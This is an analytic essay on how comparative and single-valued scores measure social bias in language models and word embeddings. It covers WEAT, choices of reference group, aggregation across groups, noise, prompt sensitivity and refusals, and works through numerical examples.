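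The rule also applies to advice based on human employers. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* recommends evaluating candidates in groups to reduce gender bias. That advice comes from an experiment with people, so an employer who follows it with a language model would need to check that the model chooses the better candidate whichever candidate is presented first.

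## How the choice of comparison group changes the score

Researchers must choose a reference group for every difference score. Those who study how a model treats women usually compare them with men, but the choice is less obvious for Asian applicants. A researcher could compare them with White applicants, Black applicants or all applicants together, and the results may differ in direction as well as size. Researchers can therefore make a sound choice of reference group only for a particular question, and the same is true when they decide how to calculate the score and which result counts as neutral.

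### A score that changes sign

Word vectors make the problem easy to see, because the numbers for one group stay fixed while the comparison changes. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the vector version of the IAT that they published in a journal the following year. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each word w gets an association score from two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones:

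s(w) = average similarity of w to the pleasant words − average similarity of w to the unpleasant words

The test then compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects:

effect size = (average s for flowers − average s for insects) / standard deviation of s across all the flowers and insects

With vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, the effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50. The effect size in the original IAT was 1.35 for the same words, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures because the "subjects" of their test are words, not people.

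Here is an invented example with one word in each set.

| Word | Similarity to "pleasant" | Similarity to "unpleasant" | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| lawyer | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| nurse | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Comparing teachers with lawyers gives 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, so teachers seem to be the more pleasant group. Comparing teachers with nurses gives 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, so teachers seem to be the less pleasant group, even though the vector for "teacher" is the same in both comparisons.

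The reversal looks large when expressed as an effect size. The standard deviation of 0.10 and 0.03 is 0.035, so the first comparison gives 0.07 / 0.035 = 2. The second gives −0.08 / 0.04 = −2. These are the test's maximum and minimum values, and comparing any two single words with different scores gives one or the other.

Larger sets of words don't fully solve this. If one group's words score 0.102 and 0.101 and the other's score 0.100 and 0.099, the scores are almost identical, but the effect size is 1.79. That is close to the 1.81 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found for the association of men's names with careers and women's names with family. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), which calls WEAT arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word vectors, treats a larger effect size as a sign of more bias. But a larger effect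 size means that the two sets of scores overlap less, and they can still differ only slightly, so researchers should also report the difference in average scores.

### Removing the second set of targets

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also describe a version with only one set of target words. Each word gets its own score:

score = (average similarity to the female words − average similarity to the male words) / standard deviation of the similarities to all these words

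Across fifty occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to US labour statistics for 2015. For names that both men and women have, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women, according to the 1990 census.

A single-valued measure scores "nurse" without comparing it to another occupation such as "lawyer", but it still compares the word's associations with two sets of attributes. Here the attributes are the social groups, so men remain the reference group for women. The measure avoids a second social group only when the attributes are something else, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

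A correlation of 0.90 also doesn't show that a score of zero means an occupation has equal numbers of men and women, because adding 0.5 to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Psychologists have struggled to locate the IAT's zero point for much the same reason.

### How the choice of words can produce an association

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that a researcher could get opposite results by choosing different attribute words. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Similar reversals occurred for "dog" and "cat", and for "bowtie" and "corsage".

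They call these associations highly significant, which overstates the case. WEAT's p-value is the share of all possible ways of dividing the target words into two equal sets that would give a larger difference than the actual division. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. With eight words on each side, there are 12,870 ways. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used sets of at least eight words in nearly all their comparisons of groups, and took the words from earlier psychological studies instead of inventing their own. The door and curtain example shows how someone could change the score by picking single words freely, but it provides little evidence about those results.

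Even established word lists can produce different scores. For one set of White and Black names, the effect size was 1.50 with the pleasant and unpleasant words from the first IAT study and 1.28 with a shorter, more recent list. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) cites a review of 178 gendered word pairs from earlier research, which found that the choice of pair can greatly affect the measured bias.

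Ethayarajh and colleagues' other objection concerns word frequency. Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, which depend on how common the words are. Suppose "door" has a vector of length 5 and an inner product of 6 with both "man" and "woman", which makes it neutral by their definition. If the vectors for "man" and "woman" have lengths 3 and 4, the cosine similarities are 6 / 15 = 0.40 and 6 / 20 = 0.30, so "door" seems to lean male by 0.10. Subtracting the score of a second neutral word may not remove this error. If "curtain" also has length 5 but an inner product of 3 with both words, its score is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, and subtracting it leaves half of the false association. Common pairs such as "man" and "woman" usually have similar frequencies, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

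Their alternative, the relational inner product association (RIPA), measures how far a word lies along the line from one group's word to the other's:

RIPA = inner product of w with (man − woman) / length of (man − woman)

In a two-dimensional example, let "man" be (3, 1) and "woman" (1, 3). Their difference is (2, −2), and dividing it by its length, 2.83, gives (0.71, −0.71). A word at (2, 2) scores 0, and a word at (2, 1) scores 0.71, which is towards "man". For several pairs of gendered words, the researcher uses the main direction that their differences share. For the type of vectors that Ethayarajh and colleagues studied, and assuming that training reproduced the text's statistics exactly, the score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the word's probability of appearing near "man" to its probability of appearing near "woman". A score of zero therefore means that the word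 is equally likely to appear near either, whereas a WEAT score of zero has no such clear meaning when word frequencies differ.

RIPA is still a contrast between two groups. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would barely affect it, as long as both pairs have roughly the same difference vector. That condition is hard to meet. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020), the difference vectors of ten such pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.5, which is far more than chance would produce but still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The same study tested four bias measures on 320 professions and found that none was robust to a change of pair. A profession and its plural could even score as biased toward opposite genders.

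A bias in word vectors may not appear in a system's behaviour, whichever formula researchers use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that WEAT was first used to show that text contains the associations known from the IAT, and only later to predict bias. Bai and colleagues found a closer relationship. Across 21 stereotypes, WEAT scores from two OpenAI embedding models had correlations of 0.62 and 0.73 with GPT-4's scores on their word test. In Llama 3 8B, where they could examine each of the 32 layers, the correlation peaked at 0.73 in layer 13 and was only 0.30, and not significant, in the last layer. A researcher who uses WEAT on a modern model therefore has to choose a layer as well as a reference group and word lists.

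### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, there are several ways to turn the comparisons into one number. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) collected metrics from 146 papers and sorted 22 of those metrics into three families. Pairwise metrics average the gaps between all pairs of groups. Background metrics compare each group with a common standard, such as the average for everyone, and usually average those gaps. Multi-group metrics summarize all the groups' scores at once, for example by calculating their standard deviation or range.

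Suppose two models decide on loan applications from four groups of equal size. The first approves 80%, 80%, 80% and 40% of the groups' applications, and the second approves 80%, 80%, 50% and 50%. For the first model, three of the six pairs of groups differ by 40 points and three don't differ at all, so the average pairwise gap is 120 / 6 = 20 points. Its overall approval rate is 70%, so the groups' gaps from this background rate are 10, 10, 10 and 30 points, which average 15.

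| Metric, in percentage points | 80, 80, 80, 40 | 80, 80, 50, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise: average gap between pairs | 20 | 20 |
| Background: average gap from the overall rate | 15 | 15 |
| Multi-group: standard deviation | 17 | 15 |
| Multi-group: highest minus lowest | 40 | 30 |

The pairwise and background metrics don't distinguish between the models, even though the first model treats one group much worse than the others. The range does show this difference. Averaging hides a single outlying group even more when there are many groups. If nineteen groups had an approval rate of 80% and one had 40%, the pairwise and background metrics would both fall to about 4 points, while the range would still be 40.

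The range doesn't show which group differs from the rest or in which direction, since rates of 80%, 40%, 40% and 40% would also give 40 points. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's result. For the first model, these would be +10, +10, +10 and −30 points from the overall rate, which shows that the last group has the lower rate. Few published metrics do this, and only two of the fifteen they tested kept the sign of the difference.

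In tests of a sentiment classifier on eight gender-related groups, the results for sentences containing the word "cis" (meaning not transgender) differed most from the rest. The classifier made unusually many mistakes on positive sentences about this group, but a metric based on mistakes on negative sentences showed no bias. So reporting a score for every group is enough only if the score measures the right kind of error.

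Some popular metrics also average the gaps incorrectly. One adds up the gaps for all pairs but divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. For four groups that gives 120 / 4 = 30 points instead of 20, and for the twenty groups above it gives 38 instead of 4. Two others, which Czarnowska and colleagues describe as very influential, add up the gaps from the background and don't divide at all. With these metrics, a study that includes more groups can report more bias even if the typical gap is no larger.

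### What to use as the background

Comparing a group with the overall average avoids treating any one group as the norm, but the average depends on the size of each group and includes the group under study. Suppose 90% of loan applicants belong to a group with a 40% approval rate, and everyone else has an 80% rate. The overall rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%. The large group is only 4 points below this average, so it appears to be treated almost normally, while the small group is 36 points above it and appears privileged. Comparing each group with everyone outside it gives a difference of 40 points in both cases.

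Czarnowska and colleagues suggest a different background for each purpose. Researchers can use all the examples to find out whether a system works worse for a group than it does in general. The privileged group is the natural background for finding out whether disadvantaged groups get worse treatment than a privileged one. Researchers who edit real sentences to mention different groups can also use the original sentence as the background. Sentences written from a template have no original, and a version that doesn't mention the group may not help much, because a model might assume that an engineer of unspecified gender is a man.

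### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Even after the researcher has chosen the groups, the size of the gap depends on how they express it. Suppose a model selects 2% of men and 1% of women for one job, and 99% of men and 98% of women for another.

| Men and women selected | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 99% and 98% | 1 point | 1.01 | 2.02 |

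The difference is best for estimating how many people a bias affects. In both cases, one more man than woman gets through for every hundred men and hundred women who apply.

The ratio better describes what a rare opportunity means to an individual. At the first employer, a woman would need about 100 applications on average to be selected once, and a man about 50. At the second, both would usually need only one. Under the four-fifths rule, the first employer would fail and the second would pass.

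The ratio between two groups depends on which outcome the researcher counts. If a model sends 99% of men and 98% of women with a medical emergency to hospital, the ratio of those rates is 1.01. But the model misses 1% of the men and 2% of the women, so women are twice as likely to be missed. When one outcome is much more harmful than the other, the researcher should count the more harmful one.

The odds ratio avoids this choice. The odds are 99 to 1 for men and 98 to 2, or 49 to 1, for women, and dividing 99 by 49 gives 2.02. Counting the missed patients instead gives the reciprocal. That makes the odds ratio useful for combining tasks with very different approval rates. But people easily mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. Rates of 90% and 80% have an odds ratio of 2.25, although the first is only an eighth higher than the second. The odds ratio also gives no usable value when a rate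 is 0% or 100%, as GPT-4's was in several of the separate yes-or-no tests.

Czarnowska and colleagues prefer differences to ratios. They argue that ratios exaggerate bias when both rates are low, understate it when both are high, and mislead readers who don't see the original rates. I think the last complaint applies to differences too. A reader told only that the gap is one percentage point can't know whether women have half the chance men have or almost the same chance. Publishing both rates solves the problem because readers can then calculate the other measures.

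### What counts as neutral

The usual target for a difference score is equal treatment, which is a reasonable standard for choosing between equally qualified applicants but doesn't suit every task.

Suppose that women make up 30% of engineers in some country, and that 40 of the 100 engineers in a model's stories are women. That is 10 percentage points below an equal split but 10 above women's real share. Someone who wants the stories to reflect the current workforce would call this a bias in favour of women, while someone who wants the stories to avoid repeating an existing imbalance would call it a bias against women.

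Real-world proportions make sense as a standard for factual questions, though the researcher still has to choose a country and a year. They are a poor standard for decisions, because past discrimination may have helped produce them. A model that hired women in proportion to their share of the existing workforce, regardless of who applied, would preserve any existing imbalance.

Researchers can also compare a model with its training text to help show where an association comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with vectors trained on Wikipedia. Negative scores meant an association with women. "Nurse" scored −0.19 in the text and −1.05 in the vectors, so training had greatly strengthened the association. "Doctor" was slightly associated with women in the text, at −0.14, but closer to neutral in the vectors, at −0.06. On average, training strengthened the associations of 68 stereotyped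 words and made no significant difference to 200 neutral ones. If the scores were compared only with zero, "nurse" would count as biased in both the text and the vectors, and the effect of training would be easy to miss.

Sometimes the right answer is to treat groups differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop that bans staff from wearing headwear. Under US law, the shop may generally refuse to allow a baseball cap but has to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. A model that gave the same answer about both would get a perfect difference score of zero but be wrong about the law. The paper reviews 37 fairness benchmarks and finds that 32 reward models for ignoring group differences. One of these is DiscrimEval, which Bai and colleagues call 70 Decisions. It counts any difference in approval as discrimination,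 even when the question is whether to go on a date with someone of a particular age or gender.

Wang and colleagues separate three kinds of benchmark by how they justify the target. Descriptive benchmarks test facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Normative benchmarks test judgments about what should happen, so their designers need to state the values behind them. Correlation benchmarks, which might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the 37 benchmarks were correlation benchmarks. They can reveal an asymmetry, but no score on them is clearly correct. Everyday tasks can have the same ambiguity, such as translating a Turkish sentence that doesn't state a doctor's gender. One solution is to offer both "he" and "she".

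Their own eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative, each have 1,000 questions where the groups differ in a relevant way and 1,000 where they don't. A model can choose either group or say that there is no difference. The researchers calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct choices of a group / all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = correct choices of a group / (correct choices of a group + choices of either group where there is no difference)

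Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. It chooses the correct group 600 times in the first set and chooses a group 200 times in the second. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero on difference awareness. One that always chose a group, and chose correctly whenever there was a difference, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.50 on contextual awareness. Both scores depend on comparing groups, but neither assumes that results should be equal across groups.

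Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two existing benchmarks, BBQ and DiscrimEval, but rarely above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

People who reject the values behind the normative questions would mark the answers differently. One question asks which groups should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, and others assume that employers should make an extra effort to recruit from underrepresented groups. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose, and generally not to average them. The factual questions are harder to dispute, and instructions to avoid bias usually made models worse at those too. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women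 were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither men nor women were. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences improved difference awareness but also made models more likely to treat groups differently when there was no reason to.

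## How noise affects comparative scores

The difference between two groups' scores contains more random error than either score alone, even with a sensible reference group, because the independent errors in the two scores add up.

Suppose researchers score many models on how favourably they write about women, and then on how favourably they write about men. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between the models rather than from chance. If the two sets vary equally and correlate at r, then:

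reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − r) / (1 − r)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.80 and their correlation is 0.60, the reliability of their difference is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. If each score has a variance of 1, 0.20 of that is error. The difference then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.80, and the two errors contribute 0.40, or half. At a correlation of 0.75, the reliability would be only 0.20. High correlations are plausible because a model that writes warmly about one group probably writes warmly about most people.

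Low reliability mainly damages rankings of models and correlations with a criterion. If every model favoured men by ten points, the difference score would have zero reliability because the models would not differ, but a researcher could still measure the gap accurately. Kurdi and colleagues found that psychology studies correlating the IAT with behaviour regularly ignored measurement error.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, but in models they can move in opposite directions, which makes the difference noisier. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, put gender questions from BBQ to twelve models, the newest from the Llama 2 family, in nine prompt formats. In the questions whose text gives the answer, half the correct answers fit a stereotype and half go against it. Accuracy is the average over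 the two halves, and the bias score is the difference between their accuracies. Across the nine formats, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B varied by 11 points and its bias score by 34. In all twelve models, the bias score varied between 2.6 and 7.2 times as much as accuracy. If the halves had moved independently, the ratio would have been about 2, so a change of format must often have raised accuracy on one half while lowering it on the other.

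### How many prompts a small gap takes

Suppose a model says yes to 91% of applicants from one group and 89% from another, and the researcher writes separate prompts for each. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the calculation is:

prompts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.91 × 0.09 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.02² ≈ 3,500

The 1.96 is the cut-off for the test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two groups' answers. Checking whether one group's rate was two points away from a fixed 90% would take about 1,760 prompts, a quarter of the 7,000 needed in total for comparing two groups. GPT-4's gap between Black and White people on 70 Decisions was smaller, at 1.6 points, and detecting it would take about 5,500 prompts per group.

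Matched prompts, which are copies of one application that differ only in the group named, reduce the number greatly. Suppose that 4% of pairs get different answers, 3% in favour of the first group and 1% in favour of the second. The gap is again two points, but now:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 780

Of those 780 pairs, about 31 would get different answers, 23 one way and 8 the other. McNemar's test, the usual one for such data, uses only these 31 pairs. The rest would mostly be strong applications that the model accepts twice and weak ones that it rejects twice. With separate prompts, one group could by chance get more weak applications, which would add noise to the gap. If the answers within a pair were unrelated, 18% of pairs would differ instead of 4%, and putting 0.18 into the formula again gives about 3,500.

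Matching helps only if the application largely determines the answer. A model that said yes at random 90% of the time would answer the two prompts differently in 18% of pairs, even if the prompts were identical.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs to test seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, with 766 to 2,500 applications for each feature that might sway a decision. Many of the effects in hiring were around three percentage points. In one loan test, where paired applications differed by a single sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Their p-value implies that the two applications got different decisions in roughly 14% of pairs. At that rate, detecting a two-point gap would take about 2,700 pairs rather than 780.

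Their analysis also shows how easily the benefit of matching can be lost. Every bias they list passed a strict version of McNemar's test, but only 67% have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. An interval based on the matched pairs would almost always exclude zero for a bias that passed this test, so these intervals probably treat the two sets of answers as unrelated.

### GPT-4 on the same test five times

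Bai and colleagues ran their word test on GPT-4 in a pilot, in a larger replication, with two other wordings, and with synonyms for the original words. Each score below averages up to 50 runs, with its 95% interval in brackets. Positive scores indicate stereotypical associations.

| Version | Arab/Muslim names | Hispanic names | The words "black" and "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.92) | 1.00 |
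| Replication | −1.00 (−1.00 to −1.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 1.00 |
| First rewording | 0.21 (−0.05 to 0.48) | 0.02 (−0.25 to 0.29) | 1.00 |
| Second rewording | 0.12 (−0.15 to 0.38) | 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.27) | 0.97 |
| Synonyms | 0.16 (−0.12 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) | 0.86 |

Across slight rewordings of the prompt, the score for Arab/Muslim names went from a clear stereotype to its complete reverse, then to values that chance could explain. The original instruction to GPT-4 was to "pick" a label for each word, and the others were to "assign" one or "choose between" the two.

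Bai and colleagues describe only one change between the pilot and the replication, a switch from names to accents in hiring, which applies to the decision test. For the word test, they list both full names, such as Ahmed al-Fayed, and single names, such as Habib, but don't say which run used which, so the names may have changed. OpenAI may also have updated GPT-4 between the winter and the spring.

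The score of exactly −1 is suspicious in itself, because the published scores don't show whether it reflects GPT-4's answers or a scoring error. GPT-4 could have given every pleasant word to the Arab or Muslim name in every run. The scoring program could also have produced −1 by failing to recognise the names in GPT-4's answers and so counting no words for either.

The scores that changed most have the narrowest intervals in the table. An interval from repeated runs of one prompt measures how much answers vary under that prompt, so it can be narrow even when another wording would give a very different score. GPT-4's average over all 21 stereotypes was much steadier, staying between 0.37 and 0.42 in the four versions after the pilot. Bai and colleagues' data therefore support a claim about GPT-4's general tendency much better than a claim about Hispanic names.

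Even that average is less certain than the thousands of prompts suggest. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit with about two billion data points, where almost any difference would be statistically significant. The researchers averaged all the scores for each entity before testing, so the sample size was the number of entities, not prompts. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' average word score across all models and stereotypes is 0.24, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.26, but treating the 21 stereotypes as the sample widens the interval to about 0.12 to 0.36. The average is still clearly above zero, but the wider interval is the relevant one for a claim about stereotypes in general.

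### Newer evidence on wording

Some of the change in a model's answers between wordings is ordinary randomness. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, wording the question five ways without changing its meaning. In 17.1% of cases, a model changed its answer to a statement at least once. To separate the effect of wording from randomness, they then compared three wordings at a time with three repeats of an identical prompt. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with identical prompts. Wording therefore had an effect beyond randomness, though the interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points.

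Each model's overall score varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings, but the order of the models changed little, except under one wording. The order changed more when Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of test, with 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapping places at least once.

These scores are single-valued because they count how often a model chose the stereotyped answer, without subtracting one group's result from another's. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a problem for single-valued metrics too, so it is not a reason to prefer them over comparative ones.

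Spreading the same number of prompts over more conditions greatly reduces error. Gan and colleagues took an average over 360 prompt templates as their standard, then estimated it from 200 answers per model. The typical error was 10.6 points when all 200 answers came from one template, and 1.9 points when they were drawn at random across all the templates. The templates varied in task, role and tone as well as in wording, so rewording a single question would probably reduce error less.

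*BanglaBBQ* (2026) describes a similar check on question answering. GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 across three wordings, but its direction was stable because all the scores were positive. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B went from the least biased of three models to the most biased, though some of that change may come from the software that ran the model, which also differed. Direction can change too. In *What's in a Name?*, a study of ChatGPT's recommendation letters, changing the prompt sometimes reversed which gender a difference favoured. The position and labels of answer options add further variation. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that telling a model that the order was random did not remove this variation.

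A score that varies less between prompts is not necessarily more accurate. Marcuzzi and colleagues wrote 54 versions of their prompts by combining different openings, instructions, endings and layouts. Scores varied less between versions when the models reasoned step by step, especially when they had to choose between two options. But reasoning also made the gaps larger, so the steadier method showed more bias. On one set of paired sentences about gender, the gap for Qwen2.5 32B was 0.17 without reasoning and 0.74 with it.

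### Separating refusals from associations

A model's refusals can also look like bias. Suppose a model sorts 100 words under the usual pairing and gets them all right. Under the reversed pairing, it refuses to sort 10 and gets the other 90 right. If the researcher counts refusals as mistakes, the model scores ten percentage points lower under the reversed pairing, although it never sorted a word wrongly.

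Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, separate invalid answers from incorrect ones by fitting two regressions. One estimates the probability that a model gives a valid answer. The other uses only the valid answers and estimates the probability that the model sorted the word correctly. Both account for some words being harder than others. Interference is the probability of sorting correctly under the usual pairing minus the probability under the reversed one.

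In each trial, the model was given a word and chose between two labels, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". In the reversed block, the labels paired men with family and women with career. Each topic had 80 words, and each model sorted each word once per block.

| Model | Interference, gender and career | Interference, gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 points (0.3 to 5.7) |
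| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 points (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.7) |

Each model gave valid answers about equally often in both blocks, so refusals did not explain these results. When Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the block labels at random, the interference fell to nearly zero, as expected.

One model showed a good deal of interference on one topic, and GPT-5 showed none that the test could detect. Averaging the six results gives 2.2 points, which would misleadingly suggest that models in general show a little interference. Even the figure of 8.6 is imprecise, since its interval runs from slight to severe interference.

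The estimates also seem to describe a typical word rather than the average over all words. GPT-5 gave valid answers in 93.8% of trials, but the regression estimate is about 98%. Allowing for the estimated spread between words lowers it to about 93%, so a few difficult words probably caused most of the failures. The interference estimates may obscure the effect of difficult words in the same way. Cohen and Kincaid also used only one prompt wording, so their intervals don't include the variation between wordings, which was large in GPT-4.

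Analysing only valid answers can hide bias if a model refuses the prompts on which it would otherwise show it. Researchers can guard against this by reporting refusals for each group. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which covers eleven models, excludes refusals and unclear answers from the bias score but reports their rates separately, so readers can see whether a model refuses more often when a prompt mentions a group.

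### What a report should contain

A report on a contrast should give each group's value, the difference and its interval, the prompt wordings, and the number of refusals. Here are invented results for a model that judged 2,000 matched pairs of applications under each of three wordings.

| Wording | Women accepted | Men accepted | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0% | 89.0% | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
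| B | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 |
| C | 92.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.4 |

The average difference is 2.0 points, but its interval depends on whether the researcher wants to know about these three wordings or about the prompts users will write. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), an audit of hiring decisions, averages the gap over four prompts and combines the errors from each. Applied to this table, that method gives an interval from about 1.5 to 2.5, which contains only one of the three differences and describes the average for these wordings alone. To draw conclusions about users' prompts, the researcher should treat the three wordings as a small sample of possible ones, which widens the interval to about −1.7 to 5.7. The most effective way to narrow it is to test more wordings.

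## What a single score detects that a comparison misses

The argument for comparisons also depends on researchers losing little when they give up single scores. Four hypothetical models illustrate what they would lose. Each model generates 1,000 texts about group A and 1,000 about group B, and the table gives the share of hostile texts.

| Model | Hostile texts about A | Hostile texts about B | Difference (B minus A) |
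|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Model 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Model 3 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Model 4 | 30% | 26% | −4 points |

Models 1 and 2 both have a difference score of 0 and a ratio of 1, although model 1 wrote 20 hostile texts and model 2 wrote 600. Anyone who picked the model with the smallest gap would also prefer model 2 to model 3, though 30% of model 2's texts about group B are hostile, compared with 5% of model 3's.

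Group B's score is 5% for model 3 and 26% for model 4, but from these scores alone a reader can't tell that group B fares worse than group A in model 3 and better in model 4. Reporting both groups' rates avoids this problem and the previous one.

A comparison can be misleading with real models too. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. Claude Opus 5 got 82.1% of them right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.4%. The bias score, which measures whether a model's mistakes lean towards or away from stereotypes, was −2.00% for Opus 5 and 1.77% for Sonnet 5. Measured by distance from zero, Sonnet 5 is very slightly less biased, but it made about 50% more mistakes. The card gives accuracy next to the bias score.

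### Harms that need no second group

The rate of hostile texts about a group is informative on its own because it should be close to zero for every group. If a chatbot calls the members of some group vermin, we can tell that something is wrong without knowing how it describes other people.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg set out the general distinction in a 1974 article, *Noncomparative Justice*. Justice means giving people their due, and sometimes what a person is due depends on others. Whether a runner deserves first prize depends on how fast everyone else ran. But an innocent defendant is due an acquittal however others are treated. A court that convicted every innocent defendant would treat them all equally and still wrong each of them. Feinberg's noncomparative cases also include unfairly derogatory judgements of people, which resemble a language model's negative statements about a group.

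Slurs are the simplest example. If a model used them equally often for every ethnic group, a comparison would show no difference between groups, but each group would still have reason to object. The same is true of dehumanising text, such as a description of refugees as an infestation, although its wording can be polite enough to get a low toxicity score.

A researcher can check whether a statement about a group is false without comparing it to what the model says about other groups. If a model writes that the Roma have no written literature, a researcher can check a library catalogue, and the statement is still false if the model makes the same mistake about the Basques. Some false statements contain a comparison, such as "left-handed people cause most car accidents". To check that one, a researcher would have to compare accident figures for left-handed and right-handed drivers, but not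 the model's remarks about them.

Erasure, which means leaving a group out, is harder to measure. Suppose a third of a town's people were Jewish before the Second World War, and a model writes a history of the town that never mentions them. A comparison with another minority would show no gap if the model left that minority out too. The text would also get a perfect toxicity score. A single score can reveal the omission only if the researcher counts the right thing, such as the share of the model's histories of the town that mention its Jewish population.

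A well-known problem in American law shows how a test based only on comparison can miss harassment. In *Holman v. Indiana* (2000), a married couple who worked for the same state department alleged that the same supervisor had sexually harassed each of them. A federal appeals court held that they had no claim for sex discrimination, because a man who harasses both sexes doesn't treat one worse than the other. That may be a fair reading of a law about discrimination, but a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot harasses people also needs to detect harassment that affects all groups equally.

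Single scores have their own weakness, because they depend on a classifier recognising hostility equally well for every group. Researchers at Google's Jigsaw unit reported in 2018 that a toxicity classifier had given high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". If a classifier wrongly flags 4% of the harmless texts about group B and none of those about group A, model 1's rates of 1% and 1% will appear as 1% and 5%, which is model 3's result. The error affects only one group, so subtracting one rate from the other doesn't remove it, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged texts to find it.

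### Closing a gap by making people worse off

Developers can shrink a gap between groups by treating the worse-off group better or the better-off group worse. Philosophers call the second method levelling down when it achieves equality without benefiting anyone. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods in machine learning level down in practice, and that researchers seldom report enough to show whether this was justified.

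Suppose a program gives each patient a risk score for cancer, and everyone above a cut-off gets a scan. The program finds 90% of the cancers in group A and 70% of those in group B. Raising the cut-off for group A until the program finds only 70% of that group's cancers would quickly remove the gap. Better data on group B might raise that group's rate to 85%, but collecting it would take time and money. With 1,000 cancer patients in each group, the results would be as follows.

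| | Found in A | Found in B | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 400 |
| Higher cut-off for A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 600 |
| Better data on B | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 250 |

The higher cut-off misses 200 more cancers than the original program and finds none that the original missed, yet it is the best option if judged by the gap alone. It does spare some healthy people in group A an unnecessary scan, but the gap doesn't measure that either. The developer could instead lower the cut-off for group B, which would find more of its cancers but also cause more false alarms.

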